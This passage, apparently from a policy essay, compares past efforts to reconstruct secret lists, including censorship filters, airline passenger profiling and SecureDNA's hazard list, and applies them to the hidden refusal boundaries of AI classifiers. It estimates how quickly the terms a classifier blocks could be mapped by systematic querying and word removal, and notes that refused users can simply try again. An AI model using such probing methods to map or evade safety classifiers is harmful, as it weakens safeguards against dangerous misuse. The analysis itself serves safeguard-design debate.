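| Secret | Who investigated | Coverage | Edge | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese internet filter, 2007 | Critics | A small part | Exact for a few terms | Some likely guesses |
| Chinese search platforms, 2023 | Critics | Extensive, but the share is unknown | Exact for the rules found, according to Citizen Lab | Not stated in the rules |
| Airline passenger profile | Two critics, mostly in theory | A general outline, from documents | Only whether the system selected a particular person | Only the general aim |
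| SecureDNA's hazard list | No known reconstruction | Broad categories, which the designers announced | Matching pieces of public hazards | General reasons, which the designers announced |
| Nuclear weapons research | A physicist in a rival country | The subject | Nothing | The military purpose, but no technical details |

In the censorship cases, critics recovered thousands of exact rules, which counts against the claim that secrecy stops only critics. But Crandall and colleagues had no account to lose, and critics of censorship, unlike critics of a biological boundary, could publish most of the blocked words without endangering anyone.

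Airport security fits the claim better, since attackers needed only one member's rating, while a critic needed to know how the system treated passengers in general. Independent researchers had a similar problem with a body scanner that the government had tested in secret. UC San Diego reports that they could test one only after buying a surplus machine on eBay. They found that, despite the secret testing, the scanner could not resist attackers who studied it. Secrecy delayed this criticism, but the finding does not show that any attacker had already discovered the weakness.

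SecureDNA's secrecy probably hinders both critics and attackers, since neither can read the list. In the fission case, a capable rival learned that a secret existed but not what it contained.

These cases are also a biased sample of who reconstructs secret lists, because critics publish their results and attackers have good reason not to. The lack of published reconstructions by attackers is therefore only weak evidence that they rarely succeed.

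### What carries over to AI systems

A keyword filter reacts to the same characters wherever they appear, so Crandall and colleagues could isolate the two characters that caused the name of a German state to be blocked. An AI classifier that judges meaning may have no keyword list to recover. Removing words from a question can change its meaning, so a different decision might reflect the new meaning rather than a rule about the missing words. The method would work better on classifiers that react mainly to surface wording, as many seemed to in the BioSecBench-Refusal tests.

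Frequent updates are a limited obstacle because a list can be tested quickly. Crandall and colleagues needed an average of 3.5 hours to test each list of 2,500 terms, or about 42 hours for all 12 subjects. At that speed, someone could have finished a survey of the same size in the three days before Anthropic first suspended Fable 5, if the company had tolerated 30,000 questions. The researchers expected the list to change, so they wanted to repeat their survey continually. The filter they tested was also unreliable and sometimes let through more than a quarter of the requests it should have blocked, but they still found many of its terms.

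The airport argument only partly applies to AI systems. A passenger who learns they are rated low risk still has to carry out an attack, and the rating could change before then. Someone who asks an AI system a dangerous question and gets a useful answer already has what they wanted, so later changes to the boundary don't matter. A refusal is also less likely to discourage them than being selected at an airport, because they can usually try again easily unless the developer bans them.

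SecureDNA can hide its list in scrambled codes because it looks for exact matches between short pieces of DNA. An AI developer could not screen ordinary prose this way, because people can express the same idea in many different ways. The developer could still copy SecureDNA's practice of explaining denials that involve public hazards. But unless it left some of those denials unexplained, any unexplained denial would reveal that the subject was on the unpublished part of the list.

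Flyorov's inference applies most directly when a new version of a model stops discussing a narrow subject that earlier versions discussed freely. An expert might conclude that the developer had recently decided the subject was dangerous, though a classifier error could also explain the change.
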